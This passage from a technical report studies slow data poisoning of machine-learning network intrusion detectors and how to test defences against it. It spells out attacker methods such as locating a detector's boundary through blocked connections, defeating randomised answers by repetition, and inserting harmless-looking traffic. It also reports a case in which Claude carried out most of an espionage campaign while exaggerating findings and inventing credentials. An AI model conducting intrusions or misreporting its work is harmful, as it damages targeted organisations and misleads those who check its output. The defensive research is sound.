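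If the running model has clearly failed, waiting several days for a parallel test may be riskier than installing a candidate that has passed tests on the recorded attacks. The operator can install the candidate immediately and keep an archived model running beside it for a while. Alerts that only the archived model raises can go to analysts instead of automatically blocking new services.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to roll back to an earlier model but did not test it. After slow poisoning, the previous version is probably poisoned too, so the operator may have to go back to a version from before the attack began. Provenance records can help find that date. The operator should also suspend automatic updates and remove the suspect data, because otherwise the next retraining could poison the model again.

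Rolling back to an earlier model also restores its weaknesses. The earlier model may miss recent attacks and raise alarms about every service added since its training. An attacker could provoke false alarms to force a rollback to a model he already knows how to evade. An automatic rollback should therefore alert an analyst, and the operator should regularly test archived models on current traffic to know how much detection each would lose.

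## How capable and well informed an attacker to assume

Most of the calculations so far assume an attacker who knows the detector well and can work on it for months. The threat of such an attacker would justify nearly every precaution described above, but each precaution costs money and takes up analysts' time. An operator therefore needs some idea of how likely that attacker is and which advantages a real one would have.

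### The case for fixing other problems first

Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked in *Outside the Closed World* why operators rarely deployed learned detectors despite years of research. They attributed this mainly to problems other than poisoning. Machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. Normal traffic varies enormously, and good data for training and testing are scarce. An anomaly detector reports only that something is unusual, so an analyst still has to work out whether it matters, and every false alarm takes up the analyst's time.

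Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest gives analysts about 1,000 false alarms a day along with nine real ones. If the analysts stop reading the alerts, an intruder can go unnoticed without poisoning the detector's training data.

Sommer and Paxson considered attackers who exploit the learning itself. They argued that this takes considerable effort, time and expertise, and that most attackers look for any vulnerable site rather than a particular victim. If so, it makes sense to solve the other problems first.

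In *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection*, Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2024) still describe adoption of machine-learning detection as poor and the systems in use as largely signature-based. They used interviews about a monitoring vendor's German business customers to create profiles of typical users. One is a support employee who works through tickets with a list of known fixes, and a bare anomaly score would not tell that person what to do. The possible obstacles they identify include unsuitable data, poor usability and conflicts with privacy rules.

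Learned detection may be more common than this suggests, because Dietz and colleagues asked what happens to academic research. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2021 that learned network detectors were gaining popularity and that an organisation can buy one from a vendor without knowing how it works.

Sceptics can also doubt that an intruder would choose slow poisoning. A stolen password may produce traffic that looks normal from the start, without months of preparing the detector. Poisoning is worth the trouble only if the detector is the main obstacle, the intruder can wait, and no easier route exists. These conditions probably hold in only a small minority of intrusions, though those may be among the most damaging.

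### Which advantages to grant

Apruzzese and colleagues object that most academic attacks on network detectors give the attacker unrealistic advantages. They warn that defenders may spend money on unrealistic threats, or wrongly conclude that no machine-learning detector can be trusted. They list five elements that an attacker may have some power over, to make the assumptions explicit. The table applies that list to slow poisoning.

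| Element | Worst case | Outsider who can send traffic | Use in slow poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reads everything and adds points | Adds some points through retraining | Essential |
| Features | Knows all of them | Guesses from public datasets and products | Helps in choosing points |
| Trained model | Knows it exactly | Has at best an imitation | Helps in placing points near the boundary |
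| Feedback | Sees every score | Sees nothing, or notices blocked connections | Shows whether the attack is progressing |
| Depth of manipulation | Edits feature values | Changes only traffic | Determines which points are possible |

Direct access to the detector is an especially hard assumption to justify. The detector is one of the best-protected parts of a network, and an attacker who controls it can bypass it. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems, Especially Dynamic Ones*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) add that an attacker who could query the detector freely could use trial and error instead of sophisticated mathematics. They cite "Real attackers don't compute gradients", a position paper by Apruzzese and others from universities and industry, which argues that real attackers use simpler methods.

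This criticism mostly concerns evasion. It applies only partly to poisoning, because retraining lets an outsider add points to the training data, and those points can be harmless. The doubts about motive apply to both kinds of attack.

BAE Systems started by assuming an attacker who knew the algorithm, the training data and the result of every classification. The team justified this by citing the threat from insiders and from intruders who already have access to the internal network. It planned to remove these assumptions one at a time but left most of that work to future research.

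Worst-case assumptions are most useful when a defence succeeds. A defence that stops an attacker who knows everything will also stop one who knows less, provided both can do the same things. If the defence fails, the test gives little idea of the actual risk. Realistic assumptions are most useful when a defence fails. If an attack works with little knowledge, the operator should act soon, but if it fails, a better-informed attacker may still succeed.

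It therefore seems sensible to treat an attacker's knowledge and their control of the training data differently. An operator usually cannot find out how much an attacker knows, and cannot take back a design that has leaked. The attacker's share of the training data is easier to estimate and limit. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling already assumes full knowledge and a limited share, and these assumptions are a good default for judging defences against slow poisoning. An attacker with unlimited control of the data defeats any detector that learns from them, so assuming one does not help to choose between designs.

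### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Attackers have tried to poison deployed security systems, although the best-known cases involve email and malware. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported in *Attacks against Machine Learning* (2018) that spammers had marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Because Google runs the filter, the report is good evidence of these attempts, but it does not show how much spam got through as a result.

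MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case involving VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share suspicious files. Somebody uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program within a short time. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of that ransomware family and found that a tool had automatically rewritten the original program. Some copies could not run but were still counted as members of the family. The uploads are well documented, but there is little evidence of their purpose. ATLAS lists the case as poisoning but does not identify the uploader or measure any damage to a detector.

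In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (2015), Reuters reported claims by two former Kaspersky employees that the company had made harmless files look malicious so that competitors' products would delete or disable them on customers' computers. Kaspersky denied the allegation, which remains unproven.

None of these three cases involves slow poisoning of a network detector. The Gmail and VirusTotal cases stood out because of their volume, which slow poisoning avoids, so they are not evidence of how common slow poisoning is. They show that someone with a motive will use whatever channel feeds a security system, such as a "not spam" button or an upload form. The methods were crude, as the sceptics would expect.

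### How quickly an attacker's knowledge goes out of date

Even if an attacker has learned a model exactly, the operator may have since replaced it. In a study first released in 2023 and later revised, elShehaby and Matrawy tested how this affects evasion. They trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and retrained them daily over three days, each time on a random sample from all the days so far. The simulated attacker knew the first day's model completely and could edit feature values directly.

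The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught under projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the features in many small steps.

| Detector | Before the attack | Attacker's knowledge is current | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Convolutional neural network | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

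Retraining restored much of the lost detection, even though the new training data contained no examples of the attack. But the fully connected network still missed about one attack in seven after two days, slightly more than after one. The support vector machine's scores returned exactly to their original values, which suggests that the old changes no longer affected it. In this dataset, different days contain different kinds of attack, so the models may have changed more from day to day than they would on an ordinary network.

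The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58.4 percent on the first day, a larger drop than one would infer from the table. The test altered normal records as well as attacks, and the network wrongly flagged many of the normal ones. A real intruder usually has no reason to alter other people's harmless traffic, so the detection rates measure evasion better than accuracy does.

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that if simple retraining weakens such a powerful attack, it should also help against more realistic ones. That does not necessarily follow. An attack fitted closely to one model may be more sensitive to retraining than a crude one. They themselves expect retraining to have little effect on random changes to packets, which do not depend on the model, although such changes work inconsistently and can even make an attack easier to detect.

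The result does not support frequent retraining as a defence against poisoning, because a poisoner needs the model to change, unlike an evader, who needs it to stay the same. Working from old knowledge is also only a small handicap for a poisoner, at least against the mean-and-radius detector, as calculated in the previous section.

Following a changing model takes labour, and AI agents may make that labour cheaper. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation against about thirty organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By Anthropic's own account, its model Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so people had to check its work. The report does not describe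 poisoning of a detector, so it is an inference that similar agents could build imitation models, watch for blocked connections and adjust inserted traffic for months at little cost. A simple script can already send traffic for a year, so if agents make slow poisoning more common, it will probably be because they replace scarce expertise. That would weaken Sommer and Paxson's argument that such attacks take too much effort.

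### What secrecy can and cannot protect

BAE Systems advises developers to hide the training data, the detector's scores and the type of algorithm. Scores are especially useful to an attacker who is poisoning the training data because they show how far each inserted point has moved the model. Without them, the attacker may not learn until the intrusion itself whether months of work have had any effect.

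The opposing view goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military codes. He held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. A leaked key is easy to replace, unlike a detector's design or a year of training data.

The mean-and-radius detector gives an idea of how much secrecy is worth. Suppose that the attacker does not know the exact boundary and, to be safe, places every point at a fraction $f$ of the radius from the current mean. The push towards the target then shrinks by the same fraction, and the ceiling on the mean's movement becomes

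$$m=\frac{f\,a\,r}{1-a}.$$

With $f=0.8$, the share needed rises from about 15 to 18 percent for the most distant of Kloft and Laskov's web attacks, and from 5.5 to 6.8 percent for the nearest. This modest gain disappears if the attacker learns the boundary.

#### Imitation models

An attacker who cannot see the detector may train a substitute model to imitate it and prepare the attack against the substitute. In *Adv-Bot* (2023), attackers train substitute models on traffic collected from machines they have infected. elShehaby and Matrawy object that the study gives these attackers half of the target's training data, far more than they would be likely to collect from infected machines.

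Other results suggest that an attacker may need less than this. The malware study by Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker with only a tenth of the data, and the attacker in Severi and colleagues' tests could find the most useful features without querying the detector. These results suggest that hiding the exact training data is a weak defence when an attacker can collect similar data elsewhere, but neither shows how well an imitation of a network detector would keep matching it through many retraining cycles.

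#### Alerts and blocked connections

An intrusion detector normally sends its alerts to the operator, so an outsider who sends a test connection does not directly learn whether it was flagged. elShehaby and Matrawy describe research that tries to infer this from side effects such as response times and lost packets. These signals also vary with the network's load and hardware, and an attacker needs long access to collect enough of them, which gives the operator more time to notice.

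Hiding the detector's scores gives little protection if the system automatically blocks whatever the detector flags, because an attacker can see whether each connection was blocked. The attacker could in principle start with one accepted and one blocked connection, repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining gap, and locate the boundary to within 1 percent of the original gap in seven attempts. Some of those attempts would raise alerts, but an operator who treats each alert separately might not see the pattern.

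An operator can reveal less to attackers by sending anomalies to an analyst and automatically blocking only attacks that match a signature, but a new attack may then continue until the analyst responds. Where that delay is too dangerous, the operator can at least group blocked connections by source and look for repeated tests near the detector's decision boundary.

#### Random answers

Randomness could make a detector's answers to an attacker's test inputs less reliable. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) tested this with an ensemble of 50 linear models, each trained on half of the features. If 80 percent of the models voted to accept an input, the system had an 80 percent chance of accepting it. Across five datasets, this reduced the attacker's success rate by 22.9 percent on average.

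A simple change to the attack recovered most of the attacker's lost success rate. The attacker sent every test input five times and trusted it only if the system accepted it every time. An input with 80 percent of the votes passes that test 33 percent of the time, and one with 98 percent passes 90 percent of the time. The repetition therefore removed most of the doubtful inputs and brought the attacker's success rate to within about 5 percent of the rate against the ensemble without randomness.

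Repeated tests are riskier for an attacker on a monitored network, where each one may raise an alert. The five datasets contained no network traffic and the experiment did not count alerts, so randomness may help more on such a network than these results suggest. But randomness also gives an intruder extra chances. If the detector accepts a dangerous connection 20 percent of the time, an intruder who tries it ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting through at least once. Random acceptance could also let points from outside the normal boundary into the training data.

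#### Hidden features

Sethi and colleagues then left half of the features out of the deployed model. About 99 percent of the attack inputs still evaded it, but a separate model trained on the hidden half accepted only 32 to 67 percent of the same inputs. This second model could have exposed the rest, and it gave the defender a signal the attacker had not yet learned to imitate. Leaving out the features lowered the deployed model's accuracy by up to 4.6 percentage points.

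They argue that hiding features in this way does not directly violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know every feature and still not know which ones matter. The defence depends on that secret, but the secret is at least somewhat like a key, because the operator can choose a different half of the features if it leaks. There are more than ten million ways to choose 13 of the 26 features, but many of them would make poor detectors, and changing the selection means training new models.

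The comparison with a key does not hold for some poisoning attacks. As with Predict-Detect, an attacker can succeed by sending harmless traffic that resembles the planned intrusion in every feature, regardless of which features the operator has hidden.

The same study gives a reason not to judge a detector only by how hard it is to evade. On artificial data with ten features, a strict one-class model let through 4 percent of attack inputs, compared with 99 percent for a two-class model. But the inputs that got past the strict model tended to be much closer to legitimate data. Sethi and colleagues conclude that such attacks are harder to detect afterwards and that retraining may not separate them from normal inputs.

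Secrecy can also hinder the defender. An organisation that buys a detector usually cannot inspect the model or its training data, so it may be unable to test the product against slow poisoning. The vendor could keep these details from the public and still give them to customers' testers or an independent laboratory. Operators have good reason to hide scores, training data and test attacks, since doing so has few drawbacks, but they should still test the detector as if the attacker knew its design.

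### What the sceptics would fund first

A sceptic would start by making the detector useful to the people who run it. Stanford teaching slides that draw on Sommer and Paxson recommend narrowing the detector's task, processing its alerts before analysts see them and adding information that speeds up the analysts' work. They also recommend classifying into known categories over searching for outliers.

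Some of this also helps against poisoning. Analysts with fewer false alarms have more time to investigate a gradual change. A classifier trained on carefully checked labels is harder to mislead than one that treats all accepted traffic as normal, although it may miss new attacks.

Narrowing a detector's task can increase the attacker's share of its training data. Suppose an attacker sends 500 of the 10,000 connections used to train a general detector, or 5 percent. If all 500 go to one server that receives 2,000 connections in total, the attacker supplies 25 percent of the training data for a detector that covers only that server. An operator who divides a large detector into smaller ones should therefore check the attacker's possible share for each one.

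The next purchase would be a signature-based detector to run beside the learned one, as BAE Systems recommends, because drift cannot erase a stored signature. An attacker who slowly poisons the learned detector would then need new attacks or altered versions of old ones to evade the signatures, and these take more skill to produce. However, BAE Systems notes that signature-based systems rarely detect even slightly modified attacks. Signatures that match packet contents also need access to unencrypted traffic.

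The learned detector and the signature system have to raise alerts independently. If the operator uses the learned detector to decide which signature alerts deserve attention, drift in the model can hide those alerts too. The operator should also exclude traffic that matches a signature from the anomaly detector's training data, even when the model considers it normal. This stops the detector from learning known attacks as normal after it has missed them once.

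Learned detectors can also help produce signatures. The Stanford slides suggest using machine learning to find informative features, then building detectors from them that do not learn. Similarly, when the anomaly detector catches a new attack, an analyst can write a signature for it before retraining can stop the model from detecting it. Software can write signatures faster, but it may learn from files or traffic that an attacker has supplied. The VirusTotal case shows how easily someone can flood such a source, so an analyst should check automatically generated signatures before they are used.

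## Testing resistance to slow poisoning over long deployments

Published tests rarely show whether these defences can withstand a year of slow poisoning. CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used datasets, covers five days. Simulating a year of weekly retraining would mean splitting it into 52 cycles of little more than two hours each, and the ordinary difference between morning and evening traffic would look like drift.

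El Mahdaouy and colleagues also report labelling errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and an artificial separation in time between attacks and normal traffic. Wrong labels are especially harmful in a poisoning test. If 1 percent of the training data labelled "normal" are really attacks, the supposedly clean run already contains as many hostile points as it would if an attacker had supplied 1 percent of that data.

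Many studies shuffle the traffic before dividing it into training and test data. The model then trains on some connections recorded later than those it is tested on, and there are no successive retraining cycles for an attacker to exploit. Other studies keep the traffic in time order but poison the data and retrain the model only once.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, came closer to slow poisoning with an attack that adds points in every round of retraining. They ran five rounds on 100 synthetic points against six standard classifiers. The attacker knew the training data and could have the current model classify any point, but could not change labels or existing data and did not know which algorithm was in use. Each new training set was the old one plus the inserted points, so no ordinary traffic arrived between rounds to pull the model back. With only five such rounds, the experiment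 was far from simulating a year on a working network.

### How Thutmose measured resistance

BAE Systems' test in the Thutmose project measures attacker effort by counting the training points an attacker must add before the detector accepts a chosen target. The software trains the detector on a random training set and checks that it flags the target. It then searches for the harmless-looking point that brings the target closest to acceptance, adds that point and retrains, repeating these steps until the detector accepts the target. Further trials with new random training sets give an average and a spread, so the result does not depend on one unusual sample.

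The procedure works with any detector that the software can train and query. Searching for each point takes the most computing time. For the centroid detector, a formula found all 545 points in about half a second, while a genetic algorithm took more than three hours to find 683. A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate points over many generations and must retrain the detector to judge each candidate. With 50 candidates and 500 generations, inserting a single point can require 25,000 retrainings.

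Using more computers shortened the running time only moderately. In one test on a hidden Markov model, BAE Systems cut the average time per point from 397 seconds on a laptop to 116 seconds on seven machines in a computing cluster. For HMMPayl, five points still took about 26 hours.

The result also depends on how good the search is. The count is an upper limit on the effort a skilled attacker would need, because a better search might succeed with a lower count, as the k-means counts of 13 and 360 points showed. Repeating the trials does not correct for a weak search, because every trial uses the same one. A tester should try several attacks, including one designed for the algorithm, and report the lowest count. If all of them fail, as they did against McPAD, the test has not measured the detector's resistance.

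For a long deployment, the main gap is that the procedure does not measure time, so 545 points count the same whether they arrive in one night or over a year. The normal data also come from the same source throughout. The software did have an option to add ordinary points at each retraining, but BAE Systems describes it for a function that tracks the target's score, not for the one that counts points until acceptance.

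### What became of the research list

BAE Systems ended its report with a list of future research. Later work has covered much of it, though seldom over many retraining cycles.

| Item on the 2016 list | Later work | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| More algorithms | Autoencoders (Kravchik and colleagues), flow classifiers (Severi and colleagues), stream learners (Nwokoye and colleagues) | Long runs with ordinary drift |
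| Different software for the same algorithm | Apparently not taken up for poisoning | Whether implementation details change the result |
| Industrial control systems | Kravchik and colleagues | More than one scaled-down plant |
| A general search that is fast enough to use | Partly, through gradient methods | Detectors whose internals the tester cannot see |
| Evasion | Many studies | Evasion and slow poisoning combined |
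| Attackers who know less | Severi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues | Realistic feedback over many cycles |
| Defences against the weaknesses found | Certificates, hidden features, filtering, drift monitors | Tests of several defences together over months |
| A module for penetration testers | Apparently not taken up | A standard tool for operators |

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that the way a candidate model scaled its features could turn a benefit from updating into a loss. A test result for a support vector machine may therefore reflect one program's preprocessing rather than the algorithm itself, and may change with different software.

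### Measuring an attack in months

An attacker who can send a thousand points can often send ten thousand, so a guarantee that holds only up to a certain number may not last long. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose to limit time instead. The attacker may insert or remove any number of training examples, but he cannot backdate them. If $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the earliest and latest examples he tampers with, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is the date when data collection ends, then

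$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{first}}+1,\qquad \text{duration}=t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}+1.$$

If an attacker poisons data from March through June for a model trained at the end of December, the poisoning begins ten months before training (its earliness) and lasts four months (its duration).

Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each recent period and lets the latest $k$ models vote. It resembles the voting among time slices that Cretu and colleagues used to clean training data, except that here the vote is the final answer. If each model trains on one month, poisoning that began $\tau$ months ago can have affected only the newest $\tau$ models. Suppose that a tie counts as an alert, and that among the older, unaffected models $A$ vote "attack" and $B$ vote "normal". The alert is certain to stand if

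$$A\ge B+\tau,$$

because even if all $\tau$ newer models vote "normal", they cannot outvote the rest.

With 24 monthly models that all recognise an intrusion, the condition becomes $24-\tau\ge\tau$, so poisoning that began within the last 12 months cannot make the system accept the intrusion. If four of the older models miss it, the limit falls to eight months.

A limit on duration is a weaker restriction on the attacker, since the poisoning may have happened at any time. If each model trains on $n$ months of data, an attack that lasts $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ models. Three months of poisoning can therefore affect up to 3 models if each trains on one month of data, but up to 14 if each trains on a year. Short training periods give much better protection if they contain enough data.

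Wang and Feizi tested the defence on the task of sorting 191,939 news headlines, published over 71 months, into 41 categories. They simulated a new model every month and tested on the last 35 months. With 24 one-month models, the answers for a sizable share of the test headlines were guaranteed not to change under poisoning that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months, and the loss of accuracy was small. The guarantees were calculated from the models' votes on clean data, without simulating an attack. But the baseline accuracy was only 54 percent, and a method that works at that level might be useless for a detector that has to keep false alarms below one in a thousand.

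The benchmark also showed that some data go out of date faster than others. Training a single model on the latest 12 months of data instead of only the latest month cut its accuracy on world news from 59 to 26 percent, but raised it on college news from 42 to 57 percent. Network traffic may well have a similar mix of services that change quickly and rare events that take a long history to learn.

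### What network traffic would change

The assumption about dates suits network traffic well because the operator's own sensor records when each connection arrives, and an outsider cannot alter that record. Training one small model per period takes no more compute than ordinary retraining, although every connection then has to go through all $k$ models.

The voting delay is a more serious problem. A legitimate new service looks abnormal to every model trained before it appeared. With 24 models and ties counted as alerts, 13 models have to learn the service before the system accepts it. That takes 13 months with monthly models and 13 weeks with weekly ones. An attacker who can fully mislead each new model needs the same amount of time to get malicious traffic accepted, so the operator cannot shorten the delay for new services without also shortening the protection. An analyst could approve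 a new service by hand, but an attacker could target that approval.

Slow poisoning can also last longer than the guarantee covers. An attacker who stays for two years affects all 24 monthly models, so voting fails for the same reason as it does with Cretu and colleagues' time slices. Temporal aggregation is better suited to a short, intense attack, where a limit on the attacker's share may fail, so the two measures should complement each other.

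Training a separate model on each week's traffic suits anomaly detectors better than classifiers that need examples of attacks, because a quiet week may contain none. Wang and Feizi's models shared a pretrained language model that turned headlines into features, and it did not change during the test. If the models instead shared a component that learned from current traffic, one poisoned update could affect every model's vote.

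A guarantee that covers a sizable share of inputs is less useful when the attacker chooses the input. A network test would therefore have to report the guarantee separately for each recorded attack, especially those with the narrowest majorities. Analysts could also use the calculation to find the shortest period of past poisoning that could have changed a particular verdict. It would be sensible to review accepted connections for which that period is very short.

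### Rules for testing in time order

The best-known rules for realistic tests over time come from *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019), a study of Android malware detectors. All training data must be older than all test data. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious examples must come from the same dates, or a model can learn to tell old software from new instead of harmless from malicious. The test data must also contain a realistic proportion of malicious examples.

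CICIDS2017 shows why the rule about dates matters for networks. Its attacks are concentrated on particular days and hours, so a detector may learn some property of the recording on those days. In a poisoning test, the attacker must also be limited to information available at the time. Points inserted in week 10 must not depend on traffic from week 11 or on a model the operator has not yet trained.

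TESSERACT also summarises performance as an average over the test period, the "area under time". This average is useful for measuring ordinary ageing but, like any long-run average, can hide a successful poisoning. A detector that flags an intrusion for 50 weeks and accepts it for two still has an average detection rate of 96 percent.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) list ten more general pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Two concern the data, which may not represent real traffic or may have wrong labels. Three concern training, where information may leak from the test data, the model may rely on accidental patterns, or researchers may tune its settings on the test set. Three concern the results, where a study may lack a simple baseline, use an unsuitable measure or ignore how rare attacks are. The remaining two are testing only in a laboratory and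 making the wrong assumptions about the attacker.

Leaks of future data into training are easy to overlook in a long test. If the software scales features with the minimum and maximum of the whole year, the January model contains information from December. Inserted points can then change the scaling in weeks before the attack begins. The tester should recalculate these values at each retraining, using only past data.

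It is just as important to test a simple baseline detector that never retrains. If it catches nearly as many attacks over the year as the detector with elaborate defences, the operator may not need to risk poisoning by retraining.

### Traffic recordings that span months or years

Several public recordings are much longer than five days, but each lacks something that a year-long poisoning test needs.

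Kyoto 2006+ comes from honeypots (decoy machines meant to attract attacks) and regular servers at Kyoto University. According to Li and colleagues, it has been collected since 2006 and has 24 features and labels for normal traffic, known attacks and unknown attacks. MAWIFlow contains flow records sampled from a backbone link's traffic between 2011 and 2021. El Mahdaouy and colleagues value its real drift but warn that its labels are incomplete. The labels come from MAWILab, which combined the outputs of several anomaly detectors, so a new detector may score well by repeating those detectors' mistakes.

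Los Alamos National Laboratory has released 58 days of records from its internal network, including logins by a team of authorised attackers. UGR'16 has about four months of flow records from a Spanish internet provider, with the researchers' own attacks added in the later part. CESNET-TLS-Year22 covers encrypted connections on a Czech research network throughout 2022, but its labels are for web services, not attacks.

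| Recording | Length | Labels | Best use in a poisoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 5 days | Attack types, with errors | Checking that the software works |
| Los Alamos | 58 days | Logins by the authorised attackers | An intruder already inside the network |
| UGR'16 | About 4 months | Attacks added by the researchers | Around 16 weekly cycles |
| CESNET-TLS-Year22 | 1 year | Web services | Ordinary drift over 52 weeks |
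| MAWIFlow | Samples from 2011 to 2021 | Incomplete, from other detectors | Ageing over years, not weekly retraining |
| Kyoto 2006+ | Several years | Normal, known attack, unknown attack | Long runs, but with far more attacks than usual |

An operator can probably do better with a year of their own flow records. These records show the drift that the detector will face, and the operator can add attacks recorded on an isolated copy of the network. El Mahdaouy and colleagues mention one tool for this, ConCap, which generates flow records with an adjustable mixture of attacks. The operator's records may contain unnoticed attacks, but that matters less if every comparison uses the same traffic.

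### A year-long test

The following protocol uses 52 weekly retraining cycles. The initial model and alert threshold come from an earlier period of trusted traffic. The first four weeks are clean, the attacker is active from week 5 to week 40, and the last 12 weeks show whether the detector recovers.

Each repetition includes a clean run and poisoned runs on the same ordinary traffic, with the same random choices. In the poisoned runs, the attacker adds points to the ordinary traffic that make up 1, 5 or 15 percent of the total. With 10,000 ordinary connections a week, that means 101, 526 or 1,765 more. These shares cover a useful range because, of the 20 web attacks that Kloft and Laskov measured, none should succeed at 5 percent and nearly all should at 15.

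The runs have to stay comparable after the attack begins. If the operator trains on a random sample, the software should assign each ordinary connection a random number at the start and reuse it in every run. Otherwise, adding one hostile connection could change which ordinary connections enter the sample.

Pairing makes the test much more precise. If a score has variance $\sigma^2$ in each run and the correlation between paired runs is $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

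$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If clean and poisoned runs on the same traffic have results with a correlation of 0.9, 30 pairs estimate the effect of poisoning as precisely as 300 clean and 300 poisoned runs on unrelated samples. This advantage will probably shrink over the year as the two models diverge and different traffic enters their training data.

In their study of ordinary drift, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues used paired runs, with 30 repetitions and identical traffic for every update policy. That was enough to estimate the benefit of larger training sets on UNSW-NB15 to within 0.15 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. However, one of their criteria, how often a newly installed model later did worse than the old one, was misleading. When the two models were equally good on average, this happened about half the time by chance, so the criterion could never show that there was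 no problem. Testers of resistance to poisoning should therefore judge the size of a difference, and should fix their criteria before the runs begin.

#### The attacker

The simulated attacker sees his own connections, the servers' replies and whether the system blocked him. He does not see scores, alerts or the retraining schedule. Each week he may change his plan based on what he has seen. He has to produce real, harmless traffic on an isolated network, so that the detector's own software calculates the features from it.

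An attacker with so little information may fail because of bad luck or a poor strategy. If a detector passes, the tester should add some runs with an attacker who has the same share but knows the model completely. Resistance to that attacker is much better evidence, for the reasons given in the previous section.

#### The alarm and review budgets

All runs need the same limit on false alarms and the same weekly cap on alerts for analysts to review, for example 200. Without fixed limits, a detector could appear to resist poisoning by flagging far more traffic. Alerts that the attacker triggers count towards the 200, since analysts on a real network would have to review them too.

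Software has to stand in for the analysts, because 200 reviews a week over several thousand simulated weeks would come to more than a million reviews. It can use the known labels and make a set proportion of mistakes. The tester should try more than one error rate, since a system that works only with perfect analysts is of little use.

### What to measure

The main result is the number of weeks until the detector first accepts the target intrusion. In some runs this will never happen, and leaving those runs out would be misleading. For example, if the intrusion gets through in 12 of 30 runs, after 20 weeks on average, that average excludes the 18 runs in which it never got through. A curve showing the proportion of runs in which the intrusion has got through by each week includes all 30.

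It also helps to record how long the target remains acceptable and how far it is from the alert threshold each week. The weekly distances show whether an attack that failed in week 40 had stalled or was about to succeed.

The tester should report attacker effort as two figures, the total number of inserted points and the largest number inserted in any week, because two attacks with the same total can differ greatly in how visible they are. The tester should also record when a drift monitor first raises an alarm in the poisoned run and how often it raises one in the clean run, since a monitor that raises an alarm every week will always appear to detect the attack early.

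Damage to other detections is the difference in detection between the poisoned and clean runs, measured on recorded attacks other than the target. Heavy damage may help the defender, since it makes the poisoning easier to notice. The clean run also shows how much the defence reduces detection when there is no poisoning.

Recovery time runs from the last inserted point until the target's distance from the threshold returns to the usual range of the clean runs. Detectors that look equally resistant during the attack can have different recovery times. Inserted points soon drop out of a short training window, but a mean-and-radius detector that keeps all its training data has 40 weeks of it when the attack stops. Twelve clean weeks with the same amount of data per week reduce the displacement of its mean by only 23 percent, and a 90 percent reduction would take 360 weeks, or almost seven years.

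### What the test costs

One clean and three poisoned conditions, with 30 repetitions of 52 cycles each, require

$$4\times30\times52=6{,}240$$

retrainings. The cost in computing time depends on the detector:

| Time per retraining | One machine | 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.3 days | 5 hours |
| 10 minutes | 43 days | 2.2 days |
| 1 hour | 260 days | 13 days |

The 120 runs are independent, so dividing them among machines is easy, but the 52 cycles within a run have to follow one another.

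These figures do not include the attacker's search. BAE Systems' genetic algorithm for HMMPayl allowed up to 10,000 trial retrainings per inserted point. At that rate, finding one point for each week the attacker is active would require up to 32 million trial retrainings over the 90 poisoned runs. The simulated attacker therefore needs a formula, a gradient method or a small imitation of the detector, and the quality of that shortcut limits what can be concluded from the test.

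Testing more intrusions also requires more retraining. Each target needs its own poisoned runs, so testing five targets instead of one raises the total to 24,960 retrainings. It makes sense to begin with ten clean runs and ten at the 15 percent share, which take 1,040 retrainings. If the target gets through quickly in all ten poisoned runs, the operator knows that the detector needs work.

Thirty repetitions are still too few to rule out a rare failure. If the detector never accepts the target in 30 runs, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a success, or 15,600 retrainings for one condition.

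All the repetitions may also use the same year of recorded data. New random samples show how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how it would differ in a year with a major software migration or on another company's network. Running six repetitions on each of five networks would probably be more informative than running 30 on one, and would take the same amount of computing.

### What only a live trial can show

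In simulation, testers can compare algorithms, retraining schedules, data limits and monitors under identical conditions, which is impossible on a live network. They can also generate drift artificially, so they know exactly how much of the model's shift the attacker caused and can check the monitor against different kinds of ordinary change.

However, recorded traffic does not change in response to the detector's decisions. When a detector wrongly blocks a real user, that person may try again, call the help desk or switch to another service, and all of these change the next week's data. A recording also cannot show whether analysts would notice a gradual pattern, how large a share an outsider could obtain before somebody intervened, or whether staff could find and remove the poisoned data afterwards.

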